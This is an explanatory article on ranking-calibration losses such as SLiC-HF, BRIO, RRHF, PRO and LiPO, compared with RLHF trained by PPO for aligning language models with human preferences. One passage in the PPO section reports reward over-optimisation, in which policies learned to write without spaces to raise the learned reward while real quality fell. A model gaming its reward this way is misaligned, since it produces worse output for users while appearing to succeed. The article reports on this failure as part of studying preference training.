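# Ranking-calibration losses and RLHF for aligning language models with human preferences

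## From supervised fine-tuning to training on preferences

A ranking-calibration loss is a training objective that pushes a language model to give a higher probability to the output people prefer out of two for the same prompt. Developers sample and rank the outputs beforehand, so the model generates no new text during training. Researchers at Google proposed the idea in 2022, and in 2023 they offered it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique ChatGPT made widely known. Researchers first compared the two methods on summaries and later on dialogue. Both methods start from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and try to fix the same shortcoming in it.

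### Fine-tuning on one reference output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an output y gives the probability of the whole output, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(y|x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

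This sum is the sequence log-likelihood. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1 and its log-likelihood is about −2.30. Each additional token adds a term of zero or less, so long outputs tend to have lower log-likelihoods than short ones, whatever their quality.

Pretraining fits these probabilities to a huge body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on examples that people wrote or chose for a task, usually one reference output per prompt, and minimises −log P(y|x) on those references. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but computes it only on the output tokens. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, which here are tokens, so the SFT model that preference training starts from is the base policy.

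The SFT loss does not compare outputs with each other. For example, a dataset might contain one reference summary for a Reddit post, while the model might plausibly write two others, one accurate and one with an invented detail. Neither of these has a term in the loss, so their relative probabilities depend on how the model generalises from the reference. If each prompt had many references, the model could learn from how often each kind of output appears. But most text generation datasets have only one reference per prompt, as Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*.

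*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), raises two further criticisms of the likelihood objective. The objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every human example in the data, including the bad ones. The second problem matters a good deal when the references are summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts.

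The classic symptom appears in beam search, which looks for high-probability outputs. At each step, the algorithm extends its k best partial outputs by every possible token and keeps the k most probable results. A larger k widens the search and usually finds an output with a higher likelihood, but that output is not always better text. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight language pairs and found that in almost all cases translations got worse beyond some beam size, which ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Adjusting the scores for length moved the best size to between 30 and 50 for most pairs, but quality still fell after that, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which exact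 search often finds that a translation model's most probable output is the empty string.

Is the single reference really to blame? One hint comes from *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022), which compares translation with grammar correction on the same neural architecture. Translation quality peaked at a beam of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction merely levelled off after 10. A sentence has many good translations and few good corrections, so the trouble shows up where one reference leaves most of the acceptable outputs unseen. That is only a correlation across tasks. The experiment by Zhao, Khalman and colleagues is better evidence, because it changes the training and leaves the architecture alone. On four summarisation datasets, their fine-tuned models got worse once the number of candidates passed an optimum. After further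 training on ranked candidates, the same models kept improving up to the 20 candidates tested. (Quality here meant word overlap with the reference summaries, which is a crude measure.)

They describe the original fault as sequence likelihoods not being "calibrated". In most of machine learning, a calibrated model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In this literature, calibration requires only that likelihoods order outputs by quality. A model that gives the better of two summaries a log-likelihood of −20 and the worse one −21 has them in the right order, even if it is wildly overconfident about facts.

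### Preference pairs and the reward model

Teaching a model which output is better requires someone to compare outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey, notes that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness are also hard to capture in a single correct answer. A preference pair records such a choice as a prompt, a preferred output y+ and a dispreferred output y−.

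In OpenAI's summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues collected several candidate summaries of each Reddit post, drawn from the current policy, the initial SFT model, the original human summary and various baselines. They sent these in pairs to paid labellers, who chose the better one. They trained the labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so even careful readers differ on about one pair in four. In a common variant, labellers rank a batch of samples from the SFT model; *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives four to nine per prompt as typical. Ranking four outputs yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

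A reward model turns these choices into a score for a single output. Developers usually start from the SFT model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and read off that number, r(x,y), at the last token of the output. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y+ preferred to y−) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y+) − r(x,y−)))

Suppose the reward model gives one summary 2.4 and another 1.4. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first summary with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Scores of 7.4 and 6.4 would also give 73%, since only the difference enters the formula. The absolute level of a reward is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting all scores so that the human reference summaries average zero.

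Training minimises −log P for the choices raters made. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first summary, which moves the two scores further apart, and 1.31 if the rater picked the second, which moves them closer together.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of OpenAI's work, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models at several sizes. These predicted the human choice on 63% of held-out comparisons at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion. Random guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors must come from disagreement among the raters, which no model could predict. The formula also assumes that all raters share one underlying scale of quality, and Liu and colleagues warn that pooling people with different values or expertise can bias the fitted reward. Any model trained against a reward model inherits these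 errors.

### The PPO loop

RLHF uses the reward model to train the policy on its own fresh outputs. The usual algorithm in the systems compared here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and it needs four models. This is the standard arrangement, as *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes it:

| Model | Starts as a copy of | Changes during PPO? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | yes | writes the outputs |
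| Reference | SFT model | no | measures how far the policy has moved |
| Reward | trained reward model | no | scores finished outputs |
| Value | trained reward model | yes | predicts the reward still to come |

One round of training then goes as follows.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes an output for each prompt in a batch. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 and a million outputs in all, which meant going through their 116,722 training prompts more than eight times.

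2. **Score.** The reward model reads each prompt with its finished output and returns r(x,y). Half-written outputs get no score.

3. **Subtract the KL penalty.** The total reward becomes

   R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β [log P_policy(y|x) − log P_reference(y|x)]

The bracket is positive when the policy gives the output a higher probability than the reference model does. Its average over the policy's own samples is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With β at 0.05, as Huang and colleagues set it, an output whose log-likelihood has risen by 10 loses 0.5 from its score. Since log-likelihoods are sums over tokens, the penalty can be computed separately for each token. In one example from their training logs, the last token has a reward of 4.50 and every earlier token has only its own penalty.

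4. **Estimate advantages.** At each token, the value model predicts how much reward the rest of the output will bring. The advantage is, in its simplest form, the reward that actually followed minus this prediction. If the value model expected 1.5 and the output went on to earn 2.0, the advantage is +0.5: the token did better than expected.

5. **Update.** Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones. PPO limits the size of the step. It tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where A is the advantage and clip holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops getting any push once it has become 20% more likely. The value model is meanwhile fitted to the observed rewards by squared error,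 and then the policy samples again.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy. The penalty does not always prevent over-optimisation, in which the learned reward rises while quality, as judged by people or a stronger judge, falls. In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues, the policy learned to write without spaces between words. The total reward rose even after subtracting the penalty, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the results to human summaries less than 20% of the time.

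The loop is also slow, because it generates text during training, and it needs a lot of memory. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) stress in *SLiC-HF* that the value and reward models may each be as large as the policy, which reduces the size of the model that fits in a given amount of memory. Some newer algorithms use less memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lambert covers at length, drops the value model and instead compares each output's reward with the average for several outputs to the same prompt. GRPO still needs fresh samples throughout training, but the ranking-calibration loss needs neither these nor a value model.

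### Two datasets and the win rate

Most comparisons between the two approaches use two public datasets. The first is Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), which consists of posts and the short summaries their writers added. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million posts for quality and for summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, leaving 123,169 for SFT. Preference training uses a separate set of 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. The compared summaries come from a mixture of models, and Huang and colleagues count 47 different pairings of policies in the training portion alone.

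*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the second dataset, which comes from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and saw two candidate replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, so the other reply counts as the better one. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The second round used replies that a preference model had picked as the best of typically 16 samples, and added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The last round used RLHF-trained models and added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons.

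These labels are noisier than the summary labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the crowdworkers did little fact-checking; they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A model that fits these preferences perfectly would also favor replies with broken links.

The usual metric on both datasets is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's output to another output for the same prompt. On TL;DR, the model's summary is often compared with the human reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues reported that human judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the references 61% of the time, while they preferred those of an SFT model ten times its size to the references 43% of the time.

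A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used people, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used a ranking model, which reads two summaries together and picks the better one, for their automatic tests and crowdworkers for the final ones. A ranking model that also chose the training pairs is biased in favor of the resulting model. Length also affects win rates, because preference training tends to make summaries longer and a longer summary can cover more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their RLHF models' win rates against the references fell by about five points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time.

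## The ranking loss and the fine-tuning term beside it

The ranking-calibration loss grew out of research on summarisation, and its early forms used no human preferences. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to rank its own candidate summaries by their overlap with a human reference. Later in 2022, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues compared several losses of this kind and called the approach sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). In 2023, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues replaced the overlap score with human preferences to create SLiC-HF ("HF" for human feedback). In each case, the full loss combines a term that trains the model to rank outputs correctly with one that keeps it near its fine-tuned starting point.

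### BRIO: ranking a model's own summaries

BRIO began with a test of BART, a pretrained model that researchers often fine-tune for summarisation. BART generated several summaries of each article in a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news, and the researchers picked the best and the worst by ROUGE, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After BRIO training, it did so 79.6% of the time.

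To compute the BRIO loss for one article, sort the candidates from best to worst, y₁ to yₙ, and add up one term for every pair with i < j:

Σ max(0, δ(j − i) − f(yᵢ) + f(yⱼ))

Here f is the length-adjusted log-likelihood. Each term stays positive until the better summary leads the worse one by a margin that grows with the distance between their ranks. The margin is δ for adjacent candidates and 4δ for the first and fifth.

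Liu, Liu and colleagues added the ranking loss to the ordinary SFT loss on the reference summary and varied the ranking loss's weight. ROUGE-1 on the news data was 44.3 at a weight of 0 (plain BART), 46.0 at 1, 47.8 at 100 and 46.8 at 1,000. Without the SFT loss, the model could no longer write usable summaries, but it still reached 47.3 when used to choose among candidates from the original BART. The model generates summaries one token at a time, and a loss that only compares finished summaries only loosely constrains the probabilities of individual tokens.

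One small finding shows how ranking can correct a flaw learned through imitation. About 3% of the reference summaries in the test set contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. BART reproduced the phrase in 96 of its test summaries. The BRIO model never did, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely scored well and training made them less likely.

### The SLiC-HF loss, step by step

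SLiC-HF works on one preference pair at a time. Its full loss is

L = max(0, δ − log P(y+|x) + log P(y−|x)) − λ log P(y_ref|x)

The first term, the ranking-calibration loss, depends only on the gap between the two outputs' log-likelihoods and is zero when the preferred output's log-likelihood is higher by at least the margin δ. The second term, the regularisation term, is the SFT loss on a target output y_ref, multiplied by a weight λ.

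With δ = 1, three pairs give these ranking losses:

| Preferred output | Other output | Lead of preferred output | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −42.0 | −41.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| −41.2 | −41.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| −41.0 | −42.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

In the top row the model has the order wrong. In the middle row the order is right but the lead is too small, so training continues to widen it. In the bottom row the pair has no further effect on the model.

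While the ranking loss is positive, the gradient of the full loss is

∇L = −∇log P(y+|x) + ∇log P(y−|x) − λ∇log P(y_ref|x)

Gradient descent raises the likelihood of the preferred output, lowers that of the other, and raises that of the reference. Once the preferred output leads the other by δ, only the reference term still affects training. Until then, the slope of the ranking loss with respect to the gap between the two is constant, so a pair in the wrong order by 10 gets no stronger push per step than a pair in the wrong order by 0.1. Because the ranking loss depends only on this gap, it can reach zero even while both likelihoods fall.

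The ranking term starts to act at the first token where the two summaries differ. If both open with "My boyfriend and I", the log-probabilities of those tokens appear in both sums with opposite signs and cancel. After the first difference, even identical words affect the term, because the model predicts them from different preceding text.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used a margin of 1 in log-likelihood, which requires the preferred output to be e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as the other. In the final runs of the 2022 work, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues used a margin of 10, which requires the preferred output to be about 22,000 times as probable. That ratio covers a whole sequence, so over 40 tokens it comes to a factor of only about 1.28 per token.

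### Four calibration losses

The 2022 experiments had no preference labels, so Zhao, Khalman and colleagues ranked candidates by their similarity to the reference. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts, over spans of one, two, four and eight tokens, rather than by counting shared words. This avoided training directly on ROUGE, which they needed for evaluation. The average gain was almost the same with either measure, at 3.20% with the internal one and 3.26% with ROUGE.

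They then compared four losses. In the table, ℓ is an output's log-likelihood and s is its similarity to the reference. The gain is the relative improvement over the fine-tuned model's score. This score is the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on each dataset, averaged over two news datasets, one of Reddit stories and one of chat conversations.

| Loss | Formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|
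| Rank | max(0, δ − ℓ₊ + ℓ₋) | 4.27% |
| Margin | max(0, δ(s₊ − s₋) − ℓ₊ + ℓ₋) | 3.63% |
| List rank | Σ max(0, δ(j − i) − ℓᵢ + ℓⱼ), over all pairs i < j | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | −Σ sᵢpᵢ | 3.47% |

SLiC-HF later adopted the rank loss. The margin loss requires a bigger lead when the better candidate is much better. The list rank loss comes from BRIO, and its margin grows with the gap in rank. The expected reward loss has no margin. In its formula, pᵢ is candidate i's share of the total probability of all the candidates, so the loss falls as probability moves to the better ones. For example, if two candidates have similarities of 0.4 and 0.6 and shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected similarity is 0.46. Swapping the shares raises it to 0.54.

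The table supports using the rank loss by default, since it is simple, needs little memory and did at least as well overall as the alternatives. It gives weaker support to Zhao, Khalman and colleagues' conclusion that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact size of the differences between them. The fine-tuned models had a combined score of about 32, to which the best loss added about 1.4 points and the worst about 1.1. The rank loss also came last of the four on the Reddit stories. The choice of starting checkpoint mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. With the expected-reward loss, the gain was 3.96% from the checkpoint with the best ROUGE and 4.93% from the one that best predicted the reference text.

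### Cross-entropy or KL

The regularisation term also comes in two forms, cross-entropy and KL divergence. The cross-entropy term is the SFT loss again. It can keep the model close to the base policy because that policy was already trained on this loss. Its effect is weak near the start and strengthens as the ranking term worsens the model's predictions on the target text. The KL term compares the current model's next-token predictions with those of the fine-tuned model at each position in the reference output. It is zero at the start and grows with any change in those predictions, whether they get better or worse.

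In the ablation by Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, cross-entropy regularisation gave a gain of 4.06% and KL regularisation gave 4.09%. With no regularisation the gain was 3.48%, about 85% as much. This is hard to reconcile with BRIO, where the model lost its ability to generate without the SFT term. The two experiments differ in their base models, margins and treatment of length, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. A cautious developer would keep the term, since it adds little overhead and the damage without it can be severe.

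The cross-entropy and KL versions give equal results, but cross-entropy uses less memory. The KL version needs predictions from both the fine-tuned model and the current model, which in practice means keeping a second copy of the weights. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues chose cross-entropy for this reason and because it fits naturally with pairwise data. They also tried the human reference from the SFT data and the best-ranked candidate from the model's own samples as y_ref. The two performed about equally well, so the method can also work on prompts without a human-written reference.

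Both SLiC regularisers differ from the KL penalty in PPO. The PPO penalty applies to outputs the policy has just sampled, so it covers whatever text the policy now produces. The SLiC regularisers measure change only on the target outputs, so the model could drift far on other text before they reflect it.

### Effects on decoding and model size

BRIO training, like SLiC, stopped wider beam searches from making summaries worse. BART's ROUGE-1 on the CNN and Daily Mail data fell from 44.3 with a beam of 4 to 42.8 with a beam of 100, while the BRIO model's rose from 47.8 to 48.2. SLiC made the biggest difference on the Reddit stories, where the fine-tuned model's score fell from 27.8 with one candidate to 24.1 with 20, while the calibrated model's stayed between 30.0 and 30.3. Using more than ten candidates brought little further gain on any of the four datasets.

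Fine-tuned models also depend on length normalisation at decoding time, which divides an output's log-likelihood by some power of its length before comparing candidates. In the SLiC experiments, removing it lowered the fine-tuned models' combined score by 5.15%. On the news data, their ROUGE-1 dropped from 44.7 to 39.4. Removing it made little difference to the calibrated models, whose gain over the normalised baseline was 3.42% with it and 3.31% without.

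Calibration also reduced repetition. On the Reddit stories, 0.90% of the fine-tuned model's summaries contained a phrase twice in a row, compared with 0.09% of the human references. After calibration, the rate was 0.12% with length normalisation and 0.03% without. Such repetition was already rare, but developers often add special rules to block it, and Zhao, Khalman and colleagues could leave those rules out.

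Better ordering may also improve calibration in the usual sense. On the CNN and Daily Mail data, BART's average confidence in its tokens was 74%, but only 37% of them counted as correct when matched against the reference. BRIO's average confidence was 67% and its accuracy was 43%, so it was still far too confident, but less so than BART.

The gains from SLiC held across models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters. Calibration sometimes helped more than increasing model size. On the CNN and Daily Mail data, a calibrated model with 200 million parameters reached a ROUGE-1 of 46.3 with ten candidates, while the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model never exceeded 45.5. On XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the larger model scored higher, at 49.0 against 46.3.

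For their final results, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues calibrated the 2-billion-parameter model on eight tasks, using the rank loss with KL regularisation:

| Task | Measure | Fine-tuned | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | ROUGE-1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| XSUM summaries | ROUGE-1 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Reddit story summaries | ROUGE-1 | 28.7 | 32.0 |
| SAMSum chat summaries | ROUGE-1 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
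| SQuAD question writing | ROUGE-L | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| MS MARCO question answering | ROUGE-L | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| WebNLG text from structured data | ROUGE-2 | 53.0 | 55.5 |
| CommonGen sentences from given concepts | ROUGE-2 | 36.2 | 38.5 |

Every task improved, and the results matched or beat the best published at the time, some of which came from models with 20 billion parameters or more. Part of the improvement may come from decoding, since the calibrated models used a beam of 10 and the fine-tuned ones a beam of 5. The bigger limitation is that both the training labels and ROUGE reward closeness to a single reference, so we can't tell from these experiments whether readers would prefer the new outputs. An output that improved on its reference would be penalized for differing from it. SLiC-HF removes this limit by ranking outputs by human preference.

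### Length normalisation and RRHF

Whether to correct for length during training is a separate decision. SLiC compares total log-likelihoods. BRIO divides each total by a power of the output's length, and so does a simpler relative of both. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, work with the average log-probability per token:

p(y) = log P(y|x) / length of y

They score several responses to each prompt with a reward model and train on

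L = Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better)) − log P(y_best|x)

The sum runs over all pairs of responses with different scores, and y_best is the response with the highest score. The ranking loss and the fine-tuning term have equal weight.

Average and total log-probability can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders. Suppose a short output has 20 tokens with a log-probability of −1.5 each, and a long one has 30 tokens at −1.2 each. The totals are −30 and −36, so the short output is more likely as a whole, but the long one has a higher average per token. If people prefer the long output, the SLiC-HF ranking loss with δ = 1 is 1 + 36 − 30 = 7, and training raises the long output's likelihood relative to the short one's. The RRHF ranking loss is zero because the long output already has the better average. If people prefer the short output, the SLiC-HF loss is zero and the RRHF loss is 0.3.

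The total gives the probability that the model produces the output when it samples, but it favours short outputs for reasons unrelated to quality. The average removes this bias but no longer corresponds directly to the sampling probability. BRIO has an adjustable exponent, where 0 gives the total, 1 gives the average, and larger values favour long outputs still more. Margins also do not carry over from one measure to another. A lead of 1 in the total is modest, but a lead of 1 in the average over 30 tokens is a lead of 30 in the total.

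RRHF's ranking loss has no margin because Yuan and colleagues found that it worked well without one and that tuning the margin took time. Without a margin, the loss is already zero when two responses are tied. The SFT term can break ties that involve the best response, because it keeps raising that response's likelihood, but it doesn't separate the second-best response from the third. Yuan and colleagues also tried giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times the weight of the SFT term, as the BRIO results suggested. Performance got worse, so a weight that works well in one set-up is apparently a poor guide to the right weight in another.

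Both the ranking loss and the fine-tuning term contribute. In an ablation on Anthropic's dialogue data, removing the ranking loss lowered the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14, where higher is better. On human-labelled pairs not used in training, the model initially assigned the human-preferred reply a higher average log-probability only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. After training, it did so 62% of the time, close to the reward model's 68%.

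*BRIDO* (2025) reuses BRIO's loss with a margin based on either the candidates' difference in rank or their difference in score. To try to reduce invented facts, it ranks candidates by their similarity to one another instead of their similarity to the reference.

### Do whole lists beat pairs?

A ranking of several outputs to one prompt contains more information than a single comparison, and reward models make such rankings easy to produce. A loss can split a ranking into pairs or treat the whole order as one observation. Using the whole order helps only with some losses, and direct comparisons mostly show small gains. In the SLiC ablation, list rank had already performed slightly worse than the plain rank loss.

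Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, developed the best-known loss over a full ranking, called PRO. It treats the ranking as a series of choices. The best response competes against all the others, then drops out; the second-best competes against those that remain, and so on. With p again the average log-probability per token, the loss is

L = −Σₖ log [ e^p(yₖ) / (e^p(yₖ) + … + e^p(yₙ)) ], for k from 1 to n − 1

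Suppose three responses, in order of preference, have averages of −1.0, −1.2 and −1.5. The best one ranks first with probability 0.41, and the second ranks above the third with probability 0.57. The whole order therefore has a probability of about 0.24, and the loss, its negative log, is about 1.44. If all three had the same average, the order would have a probability of 1/6 and the loss would be 1.79. Unlike a loss with a margin, this one never reaches zero, so it still produces a gradient when the responses are already in order.

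That may be why PRO relies more heavily on its SFT term, which trains on the top response. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and scored it with a separate reward model. When they removed the SFT term, the reward fell only from 55.4 to 53.3, but overlap with the reference replies more than halved. When they also removed a rule that makes the loss push responses of similar quality apart less strongly, the reward dropped to 46.2.

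On the original data, where each prompt has just two replies, PRO scored 55.4 and RRHF 52.3. With two replies PRO is itself a pairwise loss, so its lead cannot come from using longer lists. Adding a ChatGPT reply to each pair raised PRO's score to 68.0. But the score for plain fine-tuning on the best available reply rose even more, from 48.8 to 63.8, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better training text. A cleaner test kept the three-reply lists but removed every round of the loss except the first, so the model learned only to put the best reply above the rest. This lowered the reward by just 0.2 points when the extra reply came from ChatGPT, and by 0.6 when it came from Alpaca, a weaker model.

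Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, compared the losses more directly by applying them all to the same lists. They pointed out that these losses were already known from search-engine research, where a system learns to rank documents for a query. SLiC's rank loss corresponds to a method from 2002, and PRO's to one from 2008. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a smooth curve in place of SLiC's sharp cut-off, corresponds to a method from 2005. In their versions, all the losses measure an output's likelihood relative to the reference model, and the SLiC version has no separate regularisation term.

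For each prompt, a 770-million-parameter base policy wrote eight responses, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared them all with one another. The pairwise losses used every pair in the list. A separate language model, PaLM 2, then judged the trained models' outputs against the target texts from the SFT data:

| Loss | Type | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC version | pairs | 67.2% | 42.1% |
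| DPO | pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| PRO version | whole order | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | weighted pairs | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The loss over the whole order did no better than DPO on all pairs. LiPO-λ, the method that Liu, Qin and colleagues recommend, did better than both, though its lead on TL;DR was about the size of the statistical uncertainty. Human raters saw a larger difference on TL;DR. Choosing among three summaries, they picked LiPO-λ 40% of the time, DPO 19% and the PRO version 16%. On dialogue, they picked LiPO-λ 27% of the time and the other two 20% each. The remaining comparisons were ties.

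LiPO-λ sums the same pairwise terms as DPO but weights each one according to the difference in quality between the two responses and where the model currently ranks them in the list. Consider one list with quality scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that uses only the order treats these lists alike. If the model ranks the responses in the same positions in both lists, LiPO-λ weights the top pair in the first nearly 60 times as heavily as the top pair in the second, where the difference is probably noise. The SLiC ablation found no benefit from using the size of quality differences, but its scores measured similarity to a single reference and changed the margin, not the weight of the pair.

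Most of the losses, including the pairwise ones, improved when Liu, Qin and colleagues used more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. So a developer with a ranking model can benefit from longer lists even with a pairwise loss.

The newest work is more favourable to lists. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) turns each ranking into two distributions over responses, one weighted towards the high ranks and one towards the low ranks. Training then separates the two using a divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, and each choice of divergence gives a different loss. For a ranking of three responses, the loss based on total variation distance gives the best and middle responses upward weights of 6/9 and 1/9, and the worst a downward weight of 7/9. With only two responses,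 the method reduces to an existing pairwise one.

They compared pairwise and ranked training on lists of five, using Spearman's correlation between the model's ordering and the target, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.03 before training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO, 0.113 after DPO with a PRO-style loss over the whole order, and 0.165 with the best divergence loss. On a model that started at 0.439, the three methods reached 0.448, 0.453 and 0.486 respectively. All runs had the same number of training steps, which favours lists because a ranking of five splits into ten pairs, so a pairwise run with the same batch size covers far fewer prompts. Lists therefore made better use of each step, but pairs might catch up with longer training.

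The choice among list losses made a much bigger difference to the generated text. Haldar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare each trained model's answers with those of its base model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the total variation loss won 81% of these comparisons and DPO over the whole order, the PRO-style loss, won 57%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 55% and 49%, so training with the PRO-style loss gave no improvement over the base model.

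## How output pairs are sampled and ranked

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues tested two sources of preference pairs for SLiC-HF. In sample-and-rank, the base policy generates several summaries of each post, and a model trained on human preferences labels them. Direct training skips both steps and applies the loss to OpenAI's existing human comparisons, whose summaries came from other models. The two methods scored similarly on the main automatic test, but a flaw in that test makes the comparison hard to interpret.

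### From base policy to training pairs

In the main experiments, the policy was a 770-million-parameter version of T5, an open language model from Google, and the judge was the 11-billion-parameter version. Sample-and-rank has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the small model on about 117,000 Reddit posts and their reference summaries to get the base policy.
2. Train the judge on the 64,000 human comparisons, and keep the checkpoint that best predicts held-out human choices.
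3. Sample eight summaries of each training post from the base policy, with a temperature of 0.7 and top-k of 40.
4. Rank the eight summaries with the judge and turn the ranking into preference pairs.
5. Train the base policy on these pairs with the ranking loss and the regularisation term, without any further sampling.

Temperature and top-k control how varied the samples are. Top-k limits each choice to the 40 most probable tokens. A temperature of 0.7 raises every probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results, so a token that was three times as probable as another becomes 4.8 times as probable. Both settings keep the samples fluent but leave out text that the base policy rarely writes.

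Sampling eight summaries for each of 117,000 posts produces about 940,000 samples, close to the million that PPO uses. SLiC-HF can produce them faster because the base policy stays fixed during sampling. A developer can therefore process the whole training set in parallel and encode each post once for all eight summaries. PPO changes the policy after every batch, so it has to sample the batches one after another.

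Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used a T5 judge about 14 times the size of the policy because smaller ones did not train reliably.

Developers still use much the same method with other losses. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent trained with DPO on its own attempts at each task. A strong language model scored the attempts, and the developers paired each of the two best with each of the two worst. After dropping ties, they had about 21,000 pairs.

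### Reward model against ranking model

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues trained two models on the same human comparisons of summaries. The reward model takes a post and one summary and outputs the word "Good" or "Bad". To train it, they split each comparison into two examples, labelling the preferred summary "Good" and the other "Bad". A summary's score is the probability the trained model assigns to "Good". The ranking model takes the post and two summaries, A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one.

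On held-out comparisons, the reward model agreed with the human choice 71.34% of the time and the ranking model 73.23%. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suggest that turning comparisons into single scores adds noise. SLiC-HF can avoid that conversion because its ranking loss needs only the order of two outputs, while PPO needs a score for each output.

The Good/Bad format probably adds some noise. A decent summary that lost to an excellent one is labeled Bad, though it would have been labeled Good next to a poor one. The Bradley-Terry reward model common in RLHF doesn't have this problem, because it learns only from differences between scores. OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model was a Bradley-Terry model, and its accuracy was similar to that of both T5 judges. The two-point gap is therefore weak evidence that reading outputs in pairs works better than scoring them one at a time.

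In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found the reverse. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, a general chat model, to score responses from 0 to 9, either one at a time or two together, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the resulting pairs. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 34.03 to 43.45 with single scoring and to 41.47 with paired scoring. They suspect that scoring two responses at once overloads the judge. But they only prompted their judge, while Zhao, Joshi and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons of the same kind of summary it would judge, so both results may hold.

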